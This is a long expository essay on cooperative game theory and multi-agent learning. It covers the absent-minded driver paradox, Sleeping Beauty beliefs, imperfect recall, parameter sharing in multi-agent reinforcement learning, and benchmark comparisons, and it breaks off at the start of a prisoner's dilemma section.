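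Responding at the same time does no harm either if the taxis respond gradually. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) analyses a rule under which all players move continuously towards their current best responses. Suppose Auto starts with a 0.52 probability of driving to work and Mobile with 0.51. Each prefers to drive home, because the other is slightly more likely to drive to work, so both probabilities fall. Mobile's falls below ½ first. Auto's best response is then to drive to work, and the probabilities move apart until the taxis always make different trips.

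The paper proves that in almost every common-payoff game, this rule leads from almost every starting point to a deterministic equilibrium. The payoff never falls along the way, because each player always moves towards a strategy at least as good for the team. A team that starts near a mixed optimum therefore ends with at least its starting payoff.

### Instability as an opportunity

The taxis can thus end up with a payoff of 1 or 2 from the same saddle point, depending on how they leave it. The same risk can be measured in random games with two players and two actions whose best shared policy is mixed. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the other payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shared policy earns 0.80 on average. The worst combination of actions earns 0.33 on average, while separate policies for the two players can earn 1. By leaving the shared policy, the team could therefore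 lose up to 0.47 on average or gain up to 0.20, but it may be able to choose which way it leaves.

A designer who controls the whole team can take advantage of this by giving each member its own copy of the policy and continuing to train on the true common payoff. Small differences between the copies then grow, as they did in the XOR game. Similarly, for learners who respond to the average of their partners' past behaviour, *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2017) describes mixed equilibria as saddle points that do not maximise the common objective and tend to be unstable under learning. In the genetic model, mixtures that can persist when both players draw on one gene pool almost always disappear when each player has its own strategy, according to *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014).

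The danger is greater when nobody controls the whole team. Suppose the owners of Auto and Mobile each test a new version of their taxi with the original version of the other. Neither test will show a loss, because neither taxi can change the payoff alone. Both owners may then choose "always drive to work", perhaps because it saves a little fuel, and the home group will never get a ride. To catch this, the owners would have to test the two new versions together before deploying them.

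A stable policy avoids this danger but may still be poor. In the first taxi game, "always H" earns half as much as "always W", but it is deterministic and strict, so no small change by one taxi or both will improve it. The team can improve only by making a large joint change, whereas the coin-tossing taxis can start to improve with a very small one.

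## The absent-minded driver: a team of copies as one agent without memory

The two coin-tossing taxis run the same program. A single agent is in much the same position if it has to make the same decision twice and can't remember the first time. Game theorists say such an agent has imperfect recall, meaning that it can't remember its earlier choices or can't tell apart situations it has already been in. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

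A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the road (payoff 1). The exits look alike to him, and he knows that when he comes to one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

He would like to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, but he can't carry out that plan because he never knows which junction he is at. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by drawing at random each time. If he continues with probability p at every junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

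V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin earns 1.25. The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff peaks at 4/3.

### Two copies at two junctions

Two copies of one program can take the driver's place. Before the trip, a fair coin assigns one copy to the first junction and the other to the second, and neither learns which one it has. Each copy chooses C (continue) or E (exit). If both continue, the payoff is 1. If one continues and the other exits, the car is equally likely to exit at the first junction (payoff 0) or the second (payoff 4), so the expected payoff is 2. If both exit, the car leaves at the first junction and the payoff is 0.

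| | Copy 2: C | Copy 2: E |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1: C** | 1 | 2 |
| **Copy 1: E** | 2 | 0 |

The random assignment makes this game totally symmetric. A shared policy that continues with probability p earns p² + 2 · 2p(1 − p), which is V(p) again, so the best shared policy is also p = 2/3. By the theorem of Emmons and colleagues, this policy is a Nash equilibrium. We can also check this directly, since EU(C; x) = 2 − p and EU(E; x) = 2p both equal 4/3 at p = 2/3.

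If each copy had a fixed junction and knew it, the shared policy would not be an equilibrium. The copy at the first junction could raise the payoff from 4/3 to 2 by always continuing, or the copy at the second could instead raise it from 4/3 to 8/3 by always exiting.

Even with random assignment, the copies can continue with different probabilities, which the driver can't do. If those probabilities are 2/3 + s and 2/3 + t, the payoff is 4/3 − 3st, so the team gains when one copy goes above 2/3 and the other goes below it. If one copy always continues and the other always exits, the team earns 2. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed analysing the driver's problem as a game between two such agents. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to Gilboa and other critics, Piccione and Rubinstein object that this asymmetric equilibrium pays more than the driver can ever get. The objection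 doesn't affect the symmetric equilibrium, which is the driver's best plan.

### What should the driver think at a junction?

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he reaches a junction. This is odd, because he knew he would reach one and his preferences haven't changed.

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise, so his best plan is to continue. When he reaches a junction, he reasons that his plan takes him through both junctions, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now would earn ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, while continuing earns 1, so he wants to exit. But if he would also have exited at the first junction, he can't have passed it. He must then be at the first junction, where he should continue, which returns him to his original plan.

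For the two copies, "both continue" is therefore not an equilibrium, because either copy could raise the payoff to 2 by exiting. The theorem doesn't cover this policy because, although it is the best deterministic policy, it is not a local optimum once the copies may randomise. The payoff rises as p falls from 1. Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless think that the deterministic version shows the full puzzle, since they don't find it obvious that a rational driver must have a random device.

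The inconsistency remains even if he has one. Over many trips with p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first junction every time and the second on two trips out of three. Three fifths of the junctions he reaches are therefore first junctions, and Piccione and Rubinstein take 3/5 as the natural belief. A copy in the team would get the same number by Bayes' rule. It is assigned to the first junction with probability ½, and it is assigned to the second and sees the car arrive with probability ½ · 2/3 = 1/3. Given that the car has arrived, the probability that the copy is at the first junction is ½ / (½ + 1/3) = 3/5.

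Piccione and Rubinstein then let the driver choose a new p for this junction and any later one. If he believes he is at the first junction with probability α, he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

For α = 3/5, his original plan is worth 1.6 but p = 1/3 is worth 1.8, so he now wants to continue with half the probability he planned. Following the new plan would change his belief and therefore the best p. By this reasoning, the only plan he would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9. Evaluated at the bar, that plan is worth only 1.19.

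The driver does not get the expected gain from 1.6 to 1.8 if he reasons the same way at every junction, because he would then use p = 1/3 from the first junction on and earn V(1/3) = 1 on average. His calculation assumes that he followed the old plan at any earlier junction and will follow the new one from now on.

#### Holding the other junction fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but deny any inconsistency. Their main point is that the driver at one junction controls only what he does there. He would reach the same conclusion at the other junction, but he can't control that choice from this one. He should therefore take his choice at the other junction as given and ask whether he can gain by acting differently at this one.

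At p = 2/3 he can't. His belief is 3/5, and the two options come to

- Exit: 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5.
- Continue: 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 6/5 + 2/5 = 8/5.

Both are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to leave his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give the same calculation in their first paper and credit discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson for help with it. In their "modified multiself" approach, a separate self makes each decision and takes the choices of the other selves as given. A plan is a multiself equilibrium if no self can gain by deviating alone. They prove that every optimal plan is a multiself equilibrium, and *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, also describes this as a general phenomenon.

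The two sides disagree about whether this is the only correct way to reason. Aumann and his co-authors think that controlling the other junction from this one would take wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a rational driver should treat his present choice as a one-off that gives no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. Most of the replies they survey support exiting with probability 1/3, though for different reasons. Joseph Halpern, for example, assumes that a driver reconsiders his plan only at the first junction, which sets α to 1. Barton Lipman describes an approach that leads to exiting with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior" for a driver who can commit himself in advance, but they take no firm view on how to resolve the conflict.

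Adam Grove and Halpern point out a further oddity. In the bar, the driver would accept 4/3 to give up the trip, but at the first junction he would refuse it, because he now values the trip at 1.6. The value changes because he is now averaging over junctions instead of trips. Trips that end at the first exit pay 0 and contain one junction, while all the others contain two and so get double weight. This raises the average from 4/3 to (2 · 4/3) / (5/3) = 1.6. The driver can still compare exiting and continuing correctly with this weighting, but his average payoff per trip is still 4/3.

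#### A driver who can rewrite his program

The reply by Aumann and his co-authors relies on the driver having no control over the other junction. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a variant in which he has some. At each junction, a program calculates the probability of continuing. A screen then lets the driver type Y to have the car follow the program, or N to replace the program with one that continues with a fixed probability p* at this junction and any later one.

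Suppose the program continues with probability 2/3 and p* is 1/3. A driver who assumes that he typed Y at any earlier junction values Y at 1.6 and N at 1.8, as before. So he wants to override a program that already contains the best plan. This time, his answer controls what happens later. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the best plan fails a reasonable test of rationality.

But the screen also changes the problem. If the driver types N with probability q whenever he sees the screen, his expected payoff from the bar is

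4/3 + q/3 − 2q²/3,

which peaks at 1.375 when q = ¼. He was right to want to type N, as long as he does it only sometimes. N helps him because the new program stays installed, so a driver who sometimes types it lowers his probability of continuing more at the second junction than at the first. The screen works as a weak form of memory. At q = ¼, with the other screen's answer held fixed, Y and N are equally good, so the best plan for the enlarged problem is again a multiself equilibrium.

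### Which beliefs fit which decision theory

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider forming beliefs by counting each trip once and splitting its probability evenly among the junctions on it. With p = 2/3, a third of trips reach only the first junction and the rest reach both. The driver's belief in being at the first junction is then 1/3 + ½ · 2/3 = 2/3. If he holds the other junction's choice fixed, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the best plan is no longer an equilibrium.

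Philosophers debate the same choice between beliefs in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, and if it lands tails, they wake her twice, giving her a drug in between that erases her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

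Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that the answer depends on which decision theory Beauty follows. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for, such as what Beauty will do on another waking. Briggs uses betting arguments and measures of how accurate beliefs are to show that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

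Two bets illustrate this. Piccione and Rubinstein describe one that wins $1.10 after heads, loses $1 after tails, and is offered at every waking. A causal halfer considers each bet separately, expects ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 1 = $0.05, and accepts. But after tails she wakes twice, accepts both times, and loses $2, so she loses $0.45 on average. A causal thirder expects 1/3 · 1.10 − 2/3 · 1 = −$0.30 and refuses. An evidential halfer also refuses, because she knows that if she accepts once, she accepts every time.

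Now suppose the bet loses $3 after heads and wins $1 after tails. Accepting it every time loses $0.50 on average. An evidential thirder expects to gain 1/3 · (−3) + 2/3 · 2 = $0.33, so she accepts. She counts the second waking twice, once in her belief and once in the consequences of her choice.

The driver's problem has the same structure. The table shows the probability of continuing at which each kind of driver has no wish to change, with the payoff from the bar in brackets:

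| How the driver forms beliefs | Holds the other junction's choice fixed | Assumes the same choice at both junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every junction (thirder) | 2/3 (1.33) | 0.53 (1.28) |
| Counts every trip once (halfer) | 0.74 (1.32) | 2/3 (1.33) |

The plan to continue with probability 4/9 isn't in the table because it comes from a different assumption, that the driver's choice also applies to later junctions but not to earlier ones.

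Halfers who follow evidential decision theory can still face a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructed one for a variant of the problem, and it works against thirders as well. The argument requires that an agent's action can be evidence about what she does in situations where her information is different but symmetric, as well as where it is identical.

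#### Several kinds of situation

The driver faces only one kind of situation. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, extended the result to agents that face many. At each step, the agent acts only on its current observation of the state, with no memory of earlier observations, and its action determines the probabilities of the next state. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent works out the best policy in advance and follows it. CDT is causal decision theory. The self-indication assumption (SIA) here makes the probability of being in a state proportional to the expected number of visits to it, as in the 3/5 belief.

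Taylor proved that if a policy is the best available, then every action it uses after a given observation is the best one for a causal decision maker with these beliefs. The proof shifts a little probability from one action to another after one observation and adds up the effect over every visit where the agent makes that observation. If the shift would help a causal decision maker, it also raises the policy's expected payoff, so the policy wasn't the best. Emmons and colleagues proved their theorem with a similar argument, as they acknowledge. In a comment below Taylor's post, a reader proves the counterpart for evidential decision makers with halfer beliefs.

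The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the driver's problem also shows if the payoffs change. Suppose he gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first junction. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and get 0, so he has no reason to change. Yet he would get 2 by always continuing. If he continues with probability p, his payoff is 1 − p + 2p², which falls as p rises from 0 to ¼, so "always exit" is a local optimum, much like "always H" in the first taxi game.

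### Forgetting, copies and symmetric teams

Tewolde and colleagues observe that there doesn't appear to be a sharp distinction between an absent-minded agent, several copies of one agent, and interchangeable players who all use the same strategy. We can translate a forgetful agent into a team, or a team into a forgetful agent. To turn the agent into a team, we take each information set (a group of situations that the agent can't tell apart) and create one copy for each possible visit to it. We assign these copies to the visits at random and have them share a policy. An agent with several information sets becomes a team with several orbits.

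Conversely, a team of copies can be turned into one person who makes each member's choice in turn and forgets each one. The identical taxis, for instance, become a dispatcher who gets two calls in a morning, sends a taxi to work or home on each, and can't remember during one call whether there has been another. Her expected payoff is the same as the taxis', so her best plan is to toss a fair coin on each call.

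J. R. Isbell's 1957 interpretation, which Piccione and Rubinstein take up, is closer to the idea of a team. Isbell treated the forgetful decision maker as an organisation of many agents with the same interests. The organisation may appear to forget because it has to keep its instructions simple, or because its agents can't easily communicate.

In a symmetric team, the players correspond to the selves of the forgetful agent, and a multiself equilibrium is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The theorem about shared policies was therefore nearly available in 1997. Piccione and Rubinstein state their result only for optimal plans, but their proof compares a plan only with others that shift a small probability from one action to another, so it covers every local optimum.

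A forgetful agent who has to pick both vertices in the graph game gets the same expected payoff from a policy as two players who share that policy, so finding its best policy is also NP-hard.

Tewolde and others proved in 2023 and 2024 that finding certain kinds of equilibrium in imperfect-recall games is CLS-complete, as is finding symmetric equilibria in team games. In 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved this for the causal kind (a "CDT equilibrium", in which no single decision could be better with the others held fixed). Their result holds even when each play consists of a chance event and at most two moves, and the agent has two actions at each decision and never faces the same decision twice in one play.

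Such an agent is forgetful but not absent-minded. Their network of two-player games becomes a problem of this kind if chance picks two neighbours in the network and the agent chooses an action for each. When it chooses for one neighbour, it doesn't know which other player chance has picked or what it has chosen for that player. Each player in the network becomes one information set. An agent that forgets but never repeats a decision is therefore equivalent to a team with separate policies, and only absent-mindedness forces two members to share a policy.

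### Mixed and behavioural strategies

The word "mixed" can cause confusion when a team is treated as a single agent. An agent that makes several decisions can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it draws a complete deterministic plan once, before it starts. With a behavioural strategy, it makes a new, independent draw at every decision. The taxis toss their coins separately, so their mixed strategies correspond to behavioural strategies of the forgetful agent.

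If the driver tosses a coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", he gets 0 or 1, so he averages at most 1. If he instead tosses it at each junction to decide whether to exit, he averages 1.25. A coin tossed in the bar is like a public coin for the two taxis.

Isbell showed that randomising can help a single decision maker only if it is absent-minded. If an agent never meets the same information set twice in one play, its expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each set, so replacing a random choice with the best action never lowers that payoff. If it can meet a set twice, there are payoffs for which randomising is strictly better. For example, if the driver's payoff were 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise, the driver would get 0 from either deterministic plan and ¼ on average from tossing a fair coin at each exit.

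An agent that forgets may prefer to make a single random draw in advance when it faces an opponent. Suppose an agent hides a chest in cave A or cave B, forgets where, and later has to send a boat to collect it from one of the caves. A rival searches one cave. The agent earns 1 if the boat goes to the right cave and the rival searched the other, and the rival earns 1 otherwise. If the agent tosses a coin beforehand to choose between "chest and boat to A" and "chest and boat to B", it earns ½ on average whatever the rival does. If it has to randomize separately for the chest and the boat, it can guarantee only ¼.

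With separate draws, this game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever the rival does, the agent does best by always sending the chest and the boat to one particular cave. The rival would then search that cave, and the agent would want to switch to the other. Piccione and Rubinstein note that Isbell and the mathematician Harold Kuhn had already found that equilibria can fail to exist in this way.

But if the hider and the boat's dispatcher are separate players, there is an equilibrium in which they and the rival all toss fair coins. Neither the hider nor the dispatcher can raise their common payoff of ¼ alone, though together they could raise it to ½ by both choosing A. A single agent that reconsiders its whole plan can make this joint deviation, but each member of a team can only change its own choice. Multiself equilibrium is therefore a weaker requirement than equilibrium with the forgetful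 agent as one player.

The correspondence also assumes that if the agent can't rule out being at the first junction when it is at the second, it can't rule out being at the second when it is at the first. A real driver may recognise the first junction when he is there but be unsure at the second whether it is the first. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops the assumption and gives a case in which the best plan fails the test of Aumann and his co-authors, because a driver who holds his other choices fixed has a reason to depart from it. The paper also shows that in such problems an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

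## One neural network for a whole team: what the theorem guarantees in practice

When a team learns by parameter sharing, all the agents use the same neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes an agent's observation as input and produces a score for each action, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each agent then draws its own action at random from these probabilities.

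During training, the agents play for a while, and the program records what each agent observed, what it did and what the team earned. The program then changes the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the cycle repeats. The shared network learns from all the agents' records. If ten robots each play 1,000 steps, it gets 10,000 records, whereas ten separate networks would get 1,000 each. The number of weights also stays the same however many robots join the team.

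Both advantages made the method popular early on. Emmons and colleagues quote a 2016 paper on agents that learn to communicate, in which Jakob Foerster and others found that "parameter sharing is crucial for reaching the optimal protocol". Fu and colleagues cite the same paper, and a 2017 paper by Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, for a related practice in which the program may use information about the whole team during training, but each agent afterwards acts only on its own observations.

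Pooling also links this training method to the theorem. If the agents are interchangeable, each agent's records give the same estimate, on average, of how the payoff changes when that agent alone adjusts its weights. The sum of these n estimates estimates the gradient of the payoff when all n agents adjust together. This is the gradient formula from the second proof of the theorem, with weights in place of probabilities.

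### Agent numbers

Identity numbers let copies of one program split a task such as the XOR game, and they also work with a shared network. Many programs add each agent's number to its observation, usually as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position. The agents still share all their weights, but the network can respond differently to each number.

If each copy of the network receives its agent's number as input, the copies can play different strategies, so the theorem about symmetric optima doesn't apply to them. But a local optimum over their separate strategies is still a Nash equilibrium, because the payoff is linear in each agent's probabilities.

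This equilibrium can still be poor. Numbering the agents helps when they have to act differently, but not when they have settled on the worse of two conventions, such as "always H" in the first taxi game.

The same distinction applies to several copies of one language model that have to divide a task. If they all receive the same prompt, they are like taxis without numbers. A line such as "you are agent 3 of 5" can serve as a number if all the copies associate it with the same part of the task.

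### Retraining one agent

To improve a team at a symmetric local optimum, designers have to retrain at least two copies of the network. For a team with a shared network, Emmons and colleagues assume that training has reached such an optimum in the space of mixed strategies.

Retraining one copy can also test whether the theorem's conditions hold. If the payoff rises, either the shared policy was not a symmetric local optimum or the agents were not interchangeable.

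### Where weights and strategies come apart

The theorem is about changes to a policy's probabilities, but training changes a network's weights. A policy that no small change in weights improves may still be improved by a small change in probabilities.

**Some networks cannot vary all the probabilities independently.** Yu and colleagues let different types of unit in a battle game share one network. The network scores every type's actions, and a mask then removes those a unit doesn't have. Marines can move and attack, and medivacs can move and heal. Suppose the network gives both units the same probabilities before masking: 0.2 for north, 0.1 for south, 0.4 for attack and 0.3 for heal. After masking, a marine goes north with probability 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 and south with probability 0.14, and a medivac goes north with probability 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 and south with probability 0.17. Both are still twice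 as likely to go north as south, because a mask doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the remaining actions.

Now suppose that one marine and one medivac receive the same input, and that the team earns 1 if the marine goes north and 1 if the medivac goes south. If both units only move north or south, and the shared policy sends each north with probability p, the expected payoff is p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p. No change of weights that keeps the units to these two moves improves the payoff, yet for any p below 1 the marine alone could raise it by always going north. The game of the taxis with different permits has the same structure. Adding the unit's type to the input removes the problem.

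In the theorem, an action can be a complete plan, and the proof shifts a little probability onto a better plan. A neural network instead randomises at each decision, so its policy is a behavioural strategy. Suppose each robot in a team passes two junctions and turns left or right at each. The team earns 1 for each robot that turns left twice, 2 for each robot that turns right twice, and nothing for a robot that turns once each way.

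Suppose the network always turns left, even after a right turn. If training changes it to turn right at the first junction with probability ε, and to follow a right turn with another one with probability δ, each robot earns

(1 − ε) · 1 + ε · δ · 2 = 1 − ε(1 − 2δ).

This is less than 1 unless δ is at least ½, so no small change helps. But a single robot would double its earnings by turning right twice. If the robots could instead move probability ε directly onto the plan "right, then right", each would earn 1 + ε.

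**Softmax slows down near deterministic policies.** Consider the identical taxis, which earn 2 if they make different trips and 1 if they make the same one. Suppose their network produces one score z, and each taxi drives to work with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the payoff with respect to p is 2 − 4p. The slope with respect to z also contains the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1:

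| Probability of driving to work | Team payoff | What one taxi gains by always driving to work | Slope with respect to the score z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 0.28 | 0.168 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.144 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.019 |
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.997 | 0.002 |

As the policy gets worse, the gain available to a single taxi grows but the slope shrinks. A team could start with such a policy if it first learned to drive home together in a town with large groups, then moved to a town with small ones. If each training step raises z by the slope, it takes about 500 steps to get from p = 0.001 to p = 0.1, and about 50,000 steps to get there from p = 0.00001. Under replicator dynamics, a rare action's probability grows at nearly the same relative rate however rare the action is, so each hundredfold increase takes about the same time.

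A program that stops when the slope falls below 0.01 would report that the taxis at p = 0.001 have finished training. The slope there is not zero, so the team would escape given enough time and precise estimates. But the estimates come from play, and at p = 0.001 either taxi drives to work in only about one round in 500. Dividing the slope by 2p(1 − p) gives a better check. The result is 0.998, which is how much better W is than H for a single taxi.

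**Gaussian policies cannot change in the way the proof requires.** When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, a network commonly outputs the mean of a normal (Gaussian) distribution, from which the agent draws its action. Emmons and colleagues point out that their proof requires an agent to be able to move an arbitrarily small probability onto a single action, whereas a normal distribution can only shift or change its width.

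Suppose each of two robots chooses where to stop on a track. The team earns 1 for each robot that stops within a metre of post A and 3 for each that stops within a metre of post B, 10 metres away. The robots share a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of one metre. With the mean at A, each robot adds 0.683 to the team's expected payoff. Any small shift in the mean lowers this, and a shift of 10 centimetres lowers it to 0.680. If one robot moved its mean to B, it would add 2.05. The shared policy is therefore a local optimum in the weights but not an equilibrium. With a mixed strategy, the robots could move 1% of their probability to B and gain immediately, but a normal distribution centred near A almost never reaches B.

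Even in the last example, retraining one robot in small steps would not help. The slope of the payoff when all n agents change together is n times the slope when one agent changes alone, so if the team's slope is zero, the single agent's is too. But the team loses the guarantee that no large change to one agent's policy would help. To find out whether one agent can gain, a designer would have to train it from several new starting points while the others keep their policies.

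### Comparing shared, numbered and separate networks

The theorem describes the points where training may stop, but not how good they are or how easily training reaches them. Experiments suggest that the latter often matters more.

Fu and colleagues compared three versions of the same training method: a shared network without agent numbers, a shared network with numbers, and separate networks. In one test, a small game called Bridge, two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge too narrow for them to pass each other, and each has to reach the other's starting point. Both lose points at every step in proportion to their distance from the goal, so one should step aside at once. The best possible score is −0.48, which the agents with numbers or separate networks reached in all three training runs. The shared network without numbers averaged −0.64. Bridge has much the same structure as the XOR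 game, and the result fits the theory. Two value-decomposition methods, which score each agent's actions separately, did worse still, averaging −1.18 and −1.48.

The results were less tidy in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles from the video game *StarCraft II* in which each agent controls one unit. The table shows median win rates in percent over six training runs, for five of the ten maps:

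| Map | Shared, no numbers | Shared, with numbers | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units against 8 (3s5z) | 95.2 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| 5 units against 6 (5m_vs_6m) | 35.3 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 6 units against 8 (6h_vs_8z) | 79.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 10 units against 11 (10m_vs_11m) | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| 10 units against 12 (MMM2) | 92.3 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| Average of all ten maps | 81.7 | 94.6 | 64.0 |

Separate networks can represent every policy that a numbered network can, so their low win rates must come from training. Each separate network learns from only one agent's records. Fu and colleagues attribute the low win rates to the larger total number of weights, and note that separate networks did about as well as numbered ones on maps with few agents.

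Separate networks did better in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. They clearly beat the shared network with agent numbers in three of the six scenarios (such as 92.4% to 79.5% in an easy counter-attack), lost in one and were about level in two. Fu and colleagues didn't test a shared network without numbers there. They advise always including information that identifies the agent, and trying separate networks if there are only a few agents.

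#### Sharing only part of the network

A designer can also share only some of the weights. Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *FP3O*, gave all agents the same early layers, which process the observation, and gave each agent its own last layer, which turns the result into an action. They ran four training methods with full, partial and no sharing.

Some of their tests used Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot. The table shows average rewards for MAPPO, a widely used method that limits how much a policy can change in one update and uses information about the whole team to estimate future rewards:

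| Robot | Full sharing | Partial sharing | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 1,939 | 2,307 | 1,825 |
| Walker, 2 agents | 1,684 | 2,749 | 2,303 |
| Hopper, 3 agents | 3,373 | 2,678 | 3,390 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 3,171 | 4,433 | 4,104 |
| Swimmer, many agents | 409 | 366 | 303 |

The sixth task was a two-jointed arm. Across the four methods and six tasks, partial sharing was best in 12 of the 24 comparisons, no sharing in 8 and full sharing in 4. The scores vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 700 to 860 for MAPPO on the Walker, so small differences mean little.

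The agents that control different joints usually aren't interchangeable, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a policy that treats them alike. The Swimmer is a chain of similar segments, and three of the four methods did best on it with full sharing.

Partial sharing can do worse than both full sharing and separate networks. On the StarCraft map with 6 units against 8, MAPPO won 87.5% of its games with full sharing, 43.8% with separate networks and 15.6% with partial sharing. Fu and colleagues' separate networks had won only 11.4% on the same map with a closely related method, so implementation details can matter as much as the choice of what to share.

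#### Updating agents one after another

Zhong and colleagues argue for separate networks, and for training them in a particular way. Their main worry is that agents who all improve at the same moment may get in each other's way. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 2 if they differ, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each chooses 0 with probability 0.7. Then

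- choosing 0 earns 0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · 2 = 0.6, and
- choosing 1 earns 0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · (−1) = 1.1.

Both agents would therefore like to switch to 1. If both switch at once, the payoff falls from 0.75 to −1, the worst outcome in the game. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2 responds by always choosing 0, and the team earns 2. The best shared policy chooses 0 with probability 0.6 and earns 0.8.

Zhong and colleagues developed methods that update the agents one at a time, in a random order, with each update taking the earlier ones into account. They proved that in an idealised version the payoff never falls from one round to the next, and that the policies it settles towards are Nash equilibria. The proof requires that updating one agent leaves the others unchanged, which is false when the agents share weights.

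Feng and colleagues tested HAPPO, one of these methods, on the StarCraft map with 5 units against 6. It won 68.8% of its games with separate networks and 18.8% with one fully shared network. Zhong and colleagues also found that HAPPO ended with worse policies on two versions of the Walker when its agents shared weights.

Their most striking result comes from a simulated human body in which 17 agents each control one joint. HAPPO, with separate networks, learned to make it walk, while MAPPO with a shared network failed completely. But the two methods differ in their update rules as well as in sharing, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

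The two approaches performed about equally well in teams of mostly similar agents. Over ten of the harder StarCraft maps, HAPPO with separate networks won 84% of games on average, and MAPPO with a shared network won 88%. HATRPO, which also trains separate networks in sequence but limits each change more strictly, won 89%.

Many of the original StarCraft maps were close to solved by then, which left little room for methods to differ. A successor, SMACv2, makes the battles more random and mixes the types of unit. On its five maps, Zhong and colleagues report average win rates of 40% for HAPPO and 43% for MAPPO. On the hardest, with 10 units against 11, MAPPO won 29.7% of battles and HAPPO 16.2%. Training agents in sequence, as HAPPO does, took only 8% to 9% longer than MAPPO for 10 million steps in two tests.

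### Exploration in a very large shared team

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) looks at first like evidence against sharing one network in cooperative teams. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each agent cooperates with or defects against its four neighbours at every step. All the agents learn through one network, which estimates the value of each action from the agent's own last action and those of its neighbours.

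The agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent earns more by defecting whatever its neighbour does, and each receives only the average payoff from its own four games. They therefore have no common payoff, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a fall in cooperation here is not a failure to reach a team optimum. The study is still informative about pooled experience.

Weng and Lee varied how randomly the agents acted during training (exploration) and how strongly the payoffs favoured defection. Over 30 training runs for each setting, cooperation fell steadily as either one increased. To test whether sharing caused this, they divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. Cooperation in the divided population was less sensitive to high levels of exploration, and they conclude that limiting the sharing reduces the problem. But the divided population also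 cooperated much less to begin with, and they set the threshold for a breakdown in cooperation at 55% for the shared network and only 15% for the groups. The experiment suggests that exploration disrupts a fully shared network more easily, but it doesn't suggest that smaller groups cooperate better.

Missing information explains part of the disturbance. The pool holds 90,000 records, which 900 agents fill in 100 steps, and the neighbours' behaviour keeps changing during training, but an agent's input contains no information about this. Weng and Lee added two numbers to the input, the current exploration level and how far training had progressed. With both added, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, and even rose slightly. Adding only the exploration level gave better results than the original input at low exploration but worse results at high exploration.

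## The prisoner's dilemma and chicken: why the guarantee fails when payoffs differ

The 900 agents on Weng and Lee's grid shared a network, but each had its own payoff. When payoffs differ, a policy can be the best one for a group of copies to share even though any single copy would gain by switching to another.

In the prisoner's dilemma below, two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

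| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects

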